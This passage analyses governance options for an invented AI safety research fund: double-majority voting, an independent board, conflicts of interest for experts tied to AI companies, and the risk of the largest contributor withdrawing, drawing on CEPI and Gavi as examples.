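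Only the board with an independent majority prevents the companies from blocking a test with the help of one or two allies. But it also removes the double majority's protection for A and C, who contribute 55% of the money and could then lose every vote. They may not accept that for the fund's overall direction, even if they accept it for single grants.

The founders could combine the two, as CEPI does, and let contributors vote by double majority only on the largest commitments. CEPI's threshold of $100 million is about 3% of the money it counts for votes. For a $200 million fund, the same proportion is roughly $6 million. The Alignment Project's grants went up to £1 million, so contributors to the invented fund would not vote on grants of that size. They would vote on larger commitments, such as a shared computing contract, and could also vote on the list of priorities.

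With five independent members out of nine, the board loses its independent majority if even one of them works for an AI company. This is a real risk because many of the field's experts work for the companies or did so recently, and one of the Alignment Project's seven advisers is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. Gavi's rule that independent members have no professional connection with its work would be safer than CEPI's looser one, although it would exclude many of the people who understand the research best. They could sit on the scientific committee instead. If the companies' own member steps out when the board discusses a test, a proposal still needs five of the remaining eight votes, so the independent members can pass it if all five agree.

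Suppose instead that the companies pay but have no vote. The double majority then applies only to the $150 million from A, B, C and D. A proposal needs support from at least three of the four, and its supporters must have contributed more than $75 million in total. A still can't block a proposal alone, because the other three contributed $80 million, but any two of the four can, even if one of them is D, which contributed only $10 million. If the companies left because they had no vote, the fund would lose a quarter of its money.

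The fund would lose more if A left. A, which pays $70 million, could threaten to stop paying under any of these arrangements, as the United States showed at Gavi after it had lost its vote. Without A, the fund would have $130 million, and the companies' share would rise from 25% to 38%. Under the double majority, the companies and C would together account for $90 million of that and have four of the six votes, enough to pass any proposal. A fund that relies on A to balance the companies should therefore have A sign a five-year agreement before it accepts the companies' money.
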